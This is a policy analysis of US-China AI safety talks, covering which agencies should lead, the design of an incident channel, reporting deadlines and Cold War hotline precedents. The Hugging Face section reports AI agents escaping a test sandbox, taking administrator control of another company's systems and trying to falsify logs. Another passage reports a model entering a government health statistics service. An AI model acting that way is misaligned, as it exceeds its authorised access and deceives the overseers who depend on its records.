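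Supporters can also point out that a finance ministry does not need expertise in everything on its agenda. In 2006 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson started the Strategic Economic Dialogue with Vice Premier Wu Yi. It dealt mainly with exchange rates and market access, but it also covered energy, the environment and product safety. Paulson brought in the agencies responsible for those subjects, and in 2008 the two governments agreed on a ten-year plan for cooperation on energy and the environment. Bessent could use CAISI and the Energy Department similarly.

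Paulson's dialogue is a good precedent for periodic meetings but has little bearing on an incident channel, because his officials had about six months between sessions to consult specialists. The dialogue also showed that attention from senior political leaders can make other agencies cooperate. Testing institutes usually can't secure that cooperation themselves.

### The case against it

The Treasury has no body that tests AI models, and Bessent's other duties include taxes, government debt, sanctions and the trade relationship with China. The officials who work for him on China presumably share much of this workload. They can borrow specialists, but they have to know when they need one, and an official who has spent ten years on tariffs may not notice when a Chinese counterpart avoids a question about testing.

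Nothing published about the New York dialogue shows whether specialists attended. China Daily mentions Bessent and Greer on the American side and He Lifeng on the Chinese side. Others may have attended, but outsiders know less about who took part than they knew about Geneva.

The more serious objection is that when the same negotiators handle both trade and AI risks, either side can delay the AI talks to gain something on tariffs. A negotiator who badly wants rare earths may also decide not to press an awkward question about a dangerous model. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping any talks on export controls separate from the dialogue on AI risks.

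Bargaining could also damage trust in warnings. If Bessent's office warned Beijing a few days before a decision on chips that a Chinese company's model had a serious flaw, Chinese officials would have to wonder whether the warning was meant to justify new restrictions. Bessent gave them some reason for suspicion in his CNBC interview. While describing the military understanding, he argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks, was for American companies to stay ahead.

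Since January 2025 the Treasury has administered rules that restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced AI, so Chinese officials would not regard it as neutral, even though it is less involved in chip controls than the Commerce Department.

The Treasury also can't settle the question of chip exports. The Commerce Department writes the export rules, and Bessent had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about them. Asked about this after Shenzhen, Bessent said that all officials were committed to following the president's instructions. His authority will last only as long as Trump backs him. One benefit for AI safety is that Bessent can't trade chips for promises about AI without going back to the president and probably facing Lutnick's objections.

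Defenders of the arrangement can reasonably answer the worry about bargaining by pointing out that Chinese delegates raised export controls in Geneva, where diplomats were in charge, and would raise them with any other American lead. Bessent can at least refer such complaints to the Board of Trade, which the two presidents agreed on in May and which first met, by video, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But a separate forum for trade only helps if officials keep trade disputes there. AI and trade would be linked under any lead, and a trade negotiator is better placed than most to exploit that link.

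### The chip restrictions of 16 November

The arrangement faced its first test on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, when the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad. Existing controls limited direct sales, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in other countries and use them remotely. On 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead.

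China did not cancel the summit or drop AI from it. The Straits Times points out that Beijing, in its account of the meeting, called for coordination on AI safety without mentioning the chip restrictions. Bessent said the military understanding was unrelated to the competition between the two countries. At least in public, neither side made cooperation on AI safety conditional on chips.

The trade negotiators had met despite similar tensions before. On 12 September 2025 the United States put 23 Chinese companies on a trade blacklist. China opened two investigations of the American chip industry hours before the talks in Madrid, and the talks went ahead, according to Business Today.

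An AI dialogue attached to the trade talks may continue through disputes that would stop a defence channel. When China broke off military contacts in 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, none of its eight countermeasures affected economic talks. Trade disputes also tend to produce more meetings, because a new tariff or export rule gives negotiators something to discuss. However, the negotiators may spend those meetings on chips and neglect the AI dialogue, even if it formally continues.

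The test was also easier to pass in November because Xi was hosting a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, and cancelling his meeting with Trump would have spoiled it. Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, told The Straits Times that he was not surprised by the lack of detail on chips, because Beijing was emphasising the overall direction of relations. A working session on AI would have been easier to cancel, so if the delegations did meet on 27 November, eleven days after the restrictions, that would be better evidence than the summit. If China postponed the meeting, the chip dispute would be an obvious possible reason, though by then officials on both sides were also busy preparing for Miami.

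### What the official texts leave open

It is unclear whether the incident channel existed or could be used by the end of November. In September the governments agreed to "establish" it. On 10 November Bessent said they were establishing it. A few days later The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism, whose scope and operation were unclear.

Nobody has said publicly who will staff it. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but the staff need not come from the Treasury or any particular Chinese ministry. The job could go to a body that has taken no part in the talks so far, and that body would then have to learn from the negotiators what they meant by each term.

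The governments have not said which incidents count for notification. The American proposal to cover threats to national security suggests a high threshold, but Stan notes that the White House text contains no definition. In June 2026 an OpenAI model, during internal training and testing, entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for medical statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, according to EconoTimes. If the service had been Chinese, officials might have disagreed about whether this was an intrusion into a government computer or a minor fault with no victims, and the September texts would not have helped them decide.

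What happens after an alert is just as unclear. The recipient might have to confirm that it has read the message, or refrain from retaliating while the sender investigates. The sender might have to send a second report once it knows the cause, or give access to the technical records. Both governments could also consider their duty done after the first message. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, and warned that distrust between the governments could hinder progress.

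Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits are valuable if they build institutions that spare the presidents from intervening in every dispute. The AI arrangement does not yet have such institutions. Its known participants are a treasury secretary, a trade representative and a vice premier, and neither government has publicly named a working-level official whom the other could call about an AI model.

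## Matching topics to agencies that have knowledge and authority

Few officials in either government have both technical knowledge and the authority to make commitments, so it is hard to name a working-level contact for AI. Asia Society finds this problem in both capitals and suggests that it may be a more immediate obstacle to the new dialogue than mistrust.

### Five functions and the agencies that perform them

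An AI safety dialogue requires each government to perform five functions, and no agency in Washington or Beijing performs all of them. A government has to find out what a model can do (technical evaluation), judge what that means for its security (national-security review), and work out what any restriction would cost its companies (industrial policy). It also has to reach an understanding with the other side (diplomacy) and get approval from someone who can make its own agencies comply (political authorization).

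| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear and radiological risks | CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
| National-security review | NSA and other intelligence agencies; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Ministry of State Security; Ministry of Public Security; armed forces |
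| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | National Development and Reform Commission; industry ministry |
| Diplomacy | State Department; Treasury in the present dialogue | Foreign ministry; He Lifeng in the present dialogue |
| Political authorization | President and White House staff | Xi and the Party commissions |

If Trump and Xi agreed that each side would warn the other about models that help amateurs make pathogens, testers would have to say how much help is dangerous. A security agency would have to decide which details to share with a rival, and economic officials would worry about frightening a company's customers. Diplomats could probably find wording that everyone accepts, but someone senior would still have to make the agencies act on it. If nobody is responsible for one of these steps, the agreement won't be carried out, and leaders will have what Asia Society calls "a channel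 rather than a process".

Governments had a similar problem in the early nuclear age, when they built new institutions only after the bomb had changed relations between the great powers. Asia Society expects AI to be harder, because private firms developed it and sell it for many uses, and no single event like the first nuclear test will force governments to act.

Some American agencies want the same job. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, has tried to make his office the lead on advanced models. Asia Society considers the office a poor fit because it mainly works on network defense, and the risks of these models go well beyond that.

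### Chinese bodies, subject by subject

China's ministries divide responsibility for AI among themselves, so a foreign government has at least five possible counterparts. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has suggested which of them suits which topic.

Sheehan would choose the Cyberspace Administration and the technical bodies under it for talks on mandatory testing. The agency has long concentrated on political content, which is a drawback, but over the past two years it has also turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of software agents. It is also close to power, since it serves as the office of a Party commission that Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Sheehan thinks it could lead a working group but probably not a whole delegation.

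Sheehan would choose the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, for a conversation about AI policy as a whole. After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders apparently gave the commission the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries, though they never announced this and outsiders don't know how well the arrangement works. He Lifeng ran the commission until 2022 and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now, so Sheehan sees it as a logical leader for the delegation. Asia Society is less convinced that it suits a dialogue on safety, because its own work on AI is mostly about data centres and industrial policy.

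China's Ministry of Science and Technology is well suited to discussing where AI research is heading and how it may affect society in the long run. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has served as the office of a Party science commission under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. It now writes fewer rules, but it advises the leadership, so it would be a good channel for an American delegation that wanted China's leaders to hear what American scientists expect from the next generation of models. The ministry has some experience of such meetings, since one of its vice ministers, a former AI scientist, represented China at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023.

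Sheehan assigns practical applications and the related standards to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also does much of the technical work behind the Cyberspace Administration's rules. He leaves multilateral questions to the foreign ministry.

His survey repeatedly finds that the people best placed to deal with Americans often lack power in the Chinese system, while more powerful officials often have little experience of dealing with foreigners or don't want to. The foreign ministry is an example of the first problem and the Cyberspace Administration of the second. A US delegation that chose to meet the foreign ministry would have smoother meetings but could come home with assurances that Chinese AI companies didn't have to follow.

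This matters a lot if Sheehan is right that the most important measures will be those each country takes at home for its own reasons. A counterpart agency's domestic influence would then matter more than its negotiating skill. He warns that bureaucratic rivalries are hard to judge from abroad and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi to the first meeting. They worried that he would make it more political, but he would also have brought direct access to Xi and authority over the regulator, which a technical delegation would lack. They quote Paul Triolo as saying that political weight helps only if both sides also bring experts from the security agencies and the laboratories. He Lifeng ultimately led the Chinese delegation.

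### The June order and the people Washington can send

The division of AI responsibilities among US agencies changed on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. He had refused to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before the planned ceremony, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes the final version as scaled back.

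The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* puts three bodies in charge of evaluating models for hacking ability: the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Secretary of War) and CISA, the Department of Homeland Security agency that protects civilian networks. It gave them 60 days to develop a classified test and design a framework through which companies can submit models. They must consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

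The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Before deciding, he consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other officials from the Department of War. NIST isn't on that list, so the civilian testers help design the process but aren't guaranteed a say in this decision, which is its most important result.

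The order narrows the gap between expertise and authority less than this suggests. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. The NSA director can therefore declare a model dangerous but can't use the order to keep it off the market. The evaluation process also covers only hacking, so the gap is unchanged for biological weapons and loss of control.

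As a result, the officials who know most about the American threshold for worrying about a model's hacking skills are now the hardest to send to talks with China. Asia Society doubts that the NSA belongs in the early rounds, because it is a core intelligence organisation. The NSA also spies on China and belongs to the Department of War, and it couldn't tell Chinese delegates the threshold anyway. CAISI's staff are easier to send, but they might not know the threshold and couldn't disclose it if they did.

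CISA may be the best compromise on this subject. It helps run the classified process, but it also routinely issues guidance to civilian agencies and to operators of power grids and hospitals, so its officials are used to deciding what they can tell people without security clearances. CNCERT, which coordinates China's response to cyberattacks, would be a natural counterpart.

The Treasury also gains from the order. It leads the evaluation process and must set up a clearinghouse in which companies and the government find software flaws and arrange fixes. Bessent can thus claim a formal role in AI security that his department lacked when Trump and Xi first agreed to talk. But his staff is still small, and Asia Society expects it to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that will want a place in the talks.

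Negotiators should probably keep the term "covered frontier model" out of the rules for the incident channel. If the term defined the notification threshold, China would be promising to respond to warnings under a test it could not see, and it might suspect Washington of changing the test when convenient.

### Does the gap explain failed talks better than mistrust?

Asia Society regards mistrust and strategic competition as fundamental, and uses the gap only to explain why talks can fail even when both leaders want them. The military memorandum on crisis communication fits this explanation, since it reportedly stalled over disagreements among American agencies.

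Relations between allies suggest that a gap between knowledge and authority rarely prevents cooperation by itself. The American and British testing institutes both have limited authority, since they need companies' consent to see unreleased models, but they have tested models alongside each other since 2024. Their governments trust each other enough that testers can share a result without anyone having to guarantee what happens next. Conversely, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary had both the facts and the authority to discuss it, but China refused his call.

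The gap between knowledge and authority seems to make low trust more damaging. An ally may accept a tester's opinion as useful in itself, but a rival also wants to know whether the tester's government stands behind it, and will give it less weight if nobody with authority is present.

The dispute over chips would continue however the two states organised their delegations. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls it the most "readily verifiable test" of whether the two sides are sincere about talking. A Chinese official who judges American intentions by the supply of chips won't change his mind because CAISI has joined the American delegation.

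Bringing knowledge and authority closer together can add to mistrust. Asia Society says technical talks already provoke suspicion on both sides. Chinese researchers argue that they can't properly assess a model's safety without access to it, and people in Washington easily take this as pressure to hand over American technology. Chinese officials see the leading American laboratories working closely with their government and conclude that the laboratories are becoming part of the national-security state. The June order gives the NSA a larger role, which brings knowledge and authority closer together but also gives Chinese officials another reason to believe this.

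Mistrust therefore better explains how little the two governments have agreed on, while the gap better explains what happens after they agree. The incident channel, for example, still had no publicly named staff by the end of November. Mistrust may have contributed to that delay too, but deciding which office will answer messages is mostly a domestic problem for each government.

### Topics on which the two countries already agree

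Starting with subjects that both governments already take seriously can reduce the burden on any lead body. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents to look for such subjects. They adapted their list of AI risks and policies from one at Georgetown University. Two of them independently graded the overlap on each item, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

"Strong" overlap meant most or all of the material showed the same understanding in both countries. "Moderate" meant some common understanding with important differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country says to its own public. They didn't measure how consistently different readers would code the same passage, so the grades are best treated as careful opinions.

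Of the eight risks tracked, only privacy received a weak grade. There was less agreement on what governments should do about the risks. The only policies that received strong grades were using AI to improve safety, for example by finding software flaws, and bringing companies, experts and officials together.

The moderate grade for "dangerous capabilities" hides large differences between subjects:

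- On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the researchers found fairly strong overlap, although American documents raised the subject more often. A Chinese draft standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024 and a later draft dropped them. The 2025 governance framework covers them.
- On hacking, both countries worried about AI that writes malicious software. American documents also worried about helping a rival's cyber forces, which is an awkward concern to raise with that rival.
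- On persuasion, American companies expressed concern and Chinese documents said little. Chinese rules on algorithms that can mobilise the public suggest that Beijing might take it up.
- On models that copy themselves or escape human oversight, there was some Chinese concern and much more American discussion.

The researchers would divide these topics among several channels. They recommend that governments discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security, with a subgroup on keeping advanced models away from criminals and terrorists. The subgroup would naturally start with the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Standards bodies would handle reliability and robustness in commercial products. Industry groups would work on labelling AI-generated content, and unofficial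 talks would cover newer ideas such as registering models above a certain size.

This division would free treasury secretaries and diplomats from handling several subjects that don't need their involvement. It also puts misuse by criminals and terrorists near the top of the official agenda, as Bessent did in May 2026 when he described the aim of the talks as making sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Fudan researchers think this framing helps because it focuses on a threat to both countries instead of their military rivalry.

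However, Siddiqui and colleagues caution that the subjects with the most common ground may not be the ones where dialogue would do the most good. Governments may most need to discuss the risks they understand differently. Even when two governments share a worry, they may not both have an agency to deal with it.

### Where counterparts exist

The likeliest pairings for six topics follow from Sheehan's and Asia Society's surveys, the June order and the two military chains of command.

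| Topic | Likeliest US body | Likeliest Chinese body | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | CAISI; NSA for hacking ability | Cyberspace Administration, with TC260 and CAICT | Yes for CAISI; none publicly known for the NSA's classified test |
| Criminal and terrorist misuse | Justice Department; CISA; Treasury for threats to banks | Ministry of Public Security | Yes |
| Biological risk | CAISI, without power over companies | No clear owner; TC260 lists the risk | **No counterpart** |
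| Loss of control | CAISI, without power over companies | TC260's working group on AI safety | Among experts only; **no US body with authority** |
| Military autonomy | Department of War | Central Military Commission | Yes, but outside China's defence ministry |
| Nuclear command | White House and Department of War; State Department for declarations | Central Military Commission; foreign ministry for declarations | For declarations; **no established contact on command systems** |

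Criminal misuse is the topic with the best-matched agencies. The June order tells the US Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and China's Ministry of Public Security enforces the law against cybercrime. The Justice Department and the ministry can both investigate and make arrests, so they could carry out an agreement without persuading another agency to act. They would still disagree about particular cases, especially if one side suspected that the other's intelligence services had employed the hackers.

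Biological risk is harder to match to an agency. Asia Society thinks weapons-related misuse may be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange, because neither government wants these capabilities to spread to others. But the Energy Department's classified tests cover nuclear and radiological risks but not biological ones. China's testing institutes don't appear to have built the ties to biosecurity experts that CAISI has. Each government would need to make an agency responsible for biological risk before the two could discuss more than general principles.

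China is arguably better organised than the United States to address loss of control. TC260 can turn its working group's ideas into standards, and the regulator above it can make companies follow them. No American agency has comparable power. The Americans could discuss a Chinese draft standard on the subject intelligently, but nobody on their side could adopt it.

Trump and Xi have shown interest in nuclear risk. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen they discussed containing the growth of nuclear arsenals, and that together with Russia's Vladimir Putin they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "must never be fought". Diplomats can draft more statements like this, but discussing software that detects missile launches would require officers from the Central Military Commission, and China would have to decide to send them.

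### How much each lead can cover

If the US defence department led the dialogue, it could settle questions about military autonomy and nuclear command, provided that the commission took part for China. It would also have the best American knowledge of AI hacking, through the NSA. It could do little about biology, crime or the behaviour of commercial models without bringing in civilians.

Testing institutes know enough to have a useful discussion of testing, biological risk and loss of control, and to help police forces understand how criminals use a model. But they couldn't commit their governments on any of these subjects.

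Diplomats can put all six topics on an agenda and may need little help with a declaration of principle. For anything more than that, White House staff have an advantage over both foreign ministries because they can convene the other agencies.

The Treasury and He Lifeng have more reach than their titles suggest. The Commerce Department restricted access to AI chips on 16 November 2026, but the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Mint. This influence over chips gives Bessent's promises more weight but makes him look less neutral to Beijing. With the right specialists, Bessent and He Lifeng could deal with model testing and criminal misuse fairly soon. Biological risk and loss of control would have to wait until Washington gave someone authority over them.

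Bessent and He Lifeng have the least authority on military subjects. Bessent could announce an understanding about military AI because Trump himself had reached it with Xi. If the Americans wanted to turn that understanding into rules for particular weapons, He would have to ask Xi to involve the Central Military Commission, over which He has no authority.

An interagency delegation can in principle cover every topic, but including many agencies doesn't ensure that it will. China sent six bodies to Geneva in 2024, but not its police ministry or its military commission, and the United States did not bring its Justice Department or the Pentagon. The delegations could have discussed model testing with some authority, but nobody in them could commit the police to joint work against criminals, the subject on which the two governments now have the best-matched agencies.

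## How an urgent warning would travel between governments

Unlike a question raised in a dialogue, an urgent warning can't be left for the next meeting if the right official is absent. It has to go through whoever is on duty at the time, and several offices will handle it before it leaves the country.

Companies report incidents to their governments, and governments notify each other. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, prefer "notification" for a voluntary message between states because "reporting" suggests a legal duty.

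### Eight steps from detection to response

Suppose that agents run by an American AI company break into a Chinese computer system by accident.

1. Detection. The company's monitoring staff see an alert, or the Chinese victim notices an intruder. Staff can lose days here, because most alerts turn out to mean little. Agents may also hide what they have done, and those that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to falsify logs, according to VOA.
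2. Report. Security staff tell the company's lawyers and executives, who decide whether to call the government and which part of it. They could try CAISI, CISA or the FBI, and each might assume that another agency had the matter in hand. Executives may prefer to wait, since an early report could become evidence in a lawsuit.
3. Checking. Technical agencies ask the company for its logs, which it can take its time over. Someone also has to ask the armed forces and intelligence agencies whether they were at work in the same Chinese network. If they were, Washington can't easily tell Beijing the whole truth.
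4. Threshold. An official compares the facts with the agreed definition of a serious incident. Neither government has published one, so today this official would have to ask a superior.
5. Authorisation. Someone senior approves the text, probably Bessent or a White House official under the present arrangement. Approval could take minutes for a form that the agencies had cleared in advance, and days for a message they had to write from scratch.
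6. Sending. The operator transmits the message, which takes minutes.
7. Receipt. The operator in Beijing has to find the people who can act on it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia's foreign ministry weeks earlier. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase.
8. Belief and response. Chinese experts compare the message with the victim's records, and their leaders decide whether the intrusion was deliberate.

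A warning about a Chinese company's AI agents would follow the same steps, starting in China. The company would probably call the internet regulator first, and He Lifeng or someone close to Xi would approve the message.

A company can also contact the victim directly without going through either government, as OpenAI eventually did after the Hugging Face attack. But a US company's lawyers would hesitate to let it call a Chinese power company without first asking the US government.

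### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for download, during a test of how well the agents could attack software. OpenAI had switched off its usual safety filters for the test and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. They escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

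On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided to let the test continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

Most sources date the attack to 11 to 13 July, but Fortune (2026), using Hugging Face's dates, puts its start on 9 July. Most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, but the rest gave them administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's computers in under 13 hours.

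Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the announcement to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI too.

On 19 July OpenAI found that something had attacked its store of software packages, and it began cancelling the exposed passwords and keys. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some more and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

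The attack began on 11 July, but nobody could have said whose software was responsible until nine days later, on 20 July. The delay was 11 days by Fortune's dates, or 23 days counting from the alert in June. No government could therefore have sent an accurate warning before 20 July, whatever channel it had.

Hugging Face, the victim, knew much sooner that something was wrong. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download), according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have had evidence of an attack from the United States for more than a week while Washington knew nothing about it.

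China would then have sent the first message on an incident channel, and it would have been a question. On 12 July, the US government could honestly have answered that it did not know but was asking its companies. The channel would be at least as useful for questions from the government whose networks are under attack as for warnings from the government with the faulty model. Bessent and most commentators describe it as a channel for warnings.

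### The Medicare case

OpenAI's other incident, in which one of its models got into Australia's Medicare statistics service, did involve a foreign government. This happened on 18 June 2026, and a report reached the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September. The dates don't show how many of those days passed before OpenAI noticed the access.

Australia is a close American ally, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. China would have reacted much worse to 84 days of silence about one of its own government databases, particularly if its security services had found the traces in July.

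A faster operator would shorten these delays only slightly. If a military command centre delivered a warning a day sooner than a civilian office, it would cut about a ninth of the delay in the Hugging Face case and little more than 1 per cent of the delay in the Medicare case. For incidents like these, a host needs good contacts with AI companies more than a fast line.

That favours CAISI over the Pentagon, at least for finding out what happened. CAISI has testing agreements with five leading companies, including OpenAI, so on 12 July it could have called all five and asked whether their agents had contacted the victim's addresses. It couldn't have forced them to check, and OpenAI might have answered in good faith that it knew of no connection. The Pentagon could have said fairly soon that no American military operation was under way, which Beijing would also have wanted to know.

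Two incidents at one company are a small sample, and in both the victim waited a long time to learn that the company's models were responsible. If an agent cut off a city's electricity, the outage would be obvious within minutes, and a slow response from the operator would matter a great deal.

### Reporting deadlines at home

Governments can shorten the second step by requiring companies to report. Their deadlines range from one hour to 15 days.

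| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
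| EU, AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" in the Act; in the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | In force; companies choose whether to sign the code |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators, to the internet regulator, the police or the authority for their sector | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 2 hours for central government bodies; 4 hours for most others | In force since November 2025 |

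The American and European reporting periods start when the company discovers the incident, so they could not have shortened the nine days before OpenAI understood what had happened. Counting from 20 July, a report would have been due by 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the European code and 4 August under California's rule, assuming each covered the incident.

California's law may well not have covered the Hugging Face incident. Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

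Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the attack met all these conditions, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden their actions. The later finding about falsified logs strengthens the case that there was deception, if OpenAI relied on those logs. The requirement of greater catastrophic risk would still be hard to meet because the attack did limited damage. A company's lawyers could argue over these terms until it was too late for an urgent warning.

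A report to California must also reach Washington, and the state office may forward it but doesn't have to. No federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and two bills on the subject, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress, according to 李 and 赫德林 in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to fixing safety problems but sets no reporting deadline. A new presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing a reporting system but has no power to impose one.

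In 2025 Anthropic promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than the company's second level of protection, and Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform governments when a model crossed certain danger thresholds without adequate safeguards, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). These promises concern what a model can do, so a company could keep them without reporting an agent that had escaped from a test.

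Because of these gaps, an American company that has signed the European code might have to report an accident to the EU within five days but not have to report it to the US government at all. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU may share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so American officials could learn about the accident from the EU.

China's deadlines are much shorter, but they apply mainly to the victim. The operator of a damaged network must report serious incidents, such as one that exposes the personal data of a million people. If a Chinese AI company's agents broke into an American hospital's network, the company's own network would be undamaged, so it might not have to report the incident under these rules. An earlier Chinese regulation on deepfakes calls for "timely" reports of illegal content, which wouldn't help the hospital either.

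Beijing has other ways to make a Chinese company disclose information. It has already sent officials from the internet regulator and the planning commission into AI laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. But many of the people who could interpret a company's logs work at research institutes that have no right to demand them.

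In a cross-border attack, the victim's government would often find out first. If the victim ran critical infrastructure in China, Beijing might hear within an hour. It would then ask Washington about an American company that might have up to 15 days to report the incident to California, or might not have to report it at all.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would hinder efforts to stop an incident, the law could require a simple notice first and the details later. Such a notice would suit an incident channel well, because a government could pass on three or four facts without waiting for the investigation.

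### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages home by commercial telegram. According to Lawfare, Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled hoping that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to the telegraph office. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line between their leaders, and it opened that August.

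The Washington-Moscow hotline carried text rather than speech. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated, which gave both leaders time to think and a written record. The American terminal was in the Pentagon's command centre. Military teams there worked in shifts and exchanged test messages with Moscow every hour, but they had no say in what the president sent.

The leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Operators at the Pentagon received the Soviet premier's first message, but nobody had planned how it would reach the president, who was supposed to answer it. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later recalled that the Pentagon had to arrange in a hurry to get the message to the White House.

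On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and American carriers launched aircraft towards it. Soviet forces in the area could have mistaken the flights for an intervention in the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate.

A government might one day have to use an incident channel to give a similar assurance about AI agents. Johnson could give his because he commanded the aircraft and his officers knew where the planes were going. But if companies in a president's country had lost control of some agents, the president could promise only that he hadn't sent them.

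### The nuclear risk reduction centres

The second Cold War arrangement deals with routine messages. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened the following year. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the defence ministry. Duty officers at both ends work around the clock and send notices of events such as missile tests, usually in an agreed format. In 2013 the two governments extended the link to cyber incidents.

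Having the two centres in different ministries has caused little trouble, because nobody at either centre has to negotiate. A duty officer who receives notice of a missile test needs to know where the missile is going, when it will launch and whom to tell. The American centre also has some military knowledge of its own. According to Karson and Koh, its director comes from the State Department and the deputy is a senior serving officer, traditionally from the Air Force.

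The centres kept working when relations were very bad. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It had notified the United States about half an hour earlier through the nuclear risk reduction channel, even though Washington was arming Ukraine. Russia had a strong reason to give notice, since an American radar crew might otherwise have wondered where the missile was heading.

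In both arrangements, the people who run the channel send messages on behalf of others. On the hotline, soldiers maintain the equipment and a civilian president decides what to write. The Soviet leadership had no reason to think a hotline message came from the American generals just because it came through the Pentagon. At the centres, diplomats and officers exchange notices for their whole governments, and the leaders rarely need to see them.

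The choice of operator for an AI channel can be fairly practical, provided that the recipient knows who approved the message. Any well-run duty office could send a standard form saying that an American company's AI agents had entered a Chinese network at a certain time. But only someone who could speak for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could give an assurance that the United States had not ordered the intrusion. That person may be asleep when the first notice goes out, so the channel must let the operator send the facts first and add the assurance later.

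Nuclear notices are only a partial model for AI warnings. A government plans its missile tests, so it can announce them in advance, but it will often learn about an AI incident from a company or the victim after the damage has begun.

### What should trigger a notice

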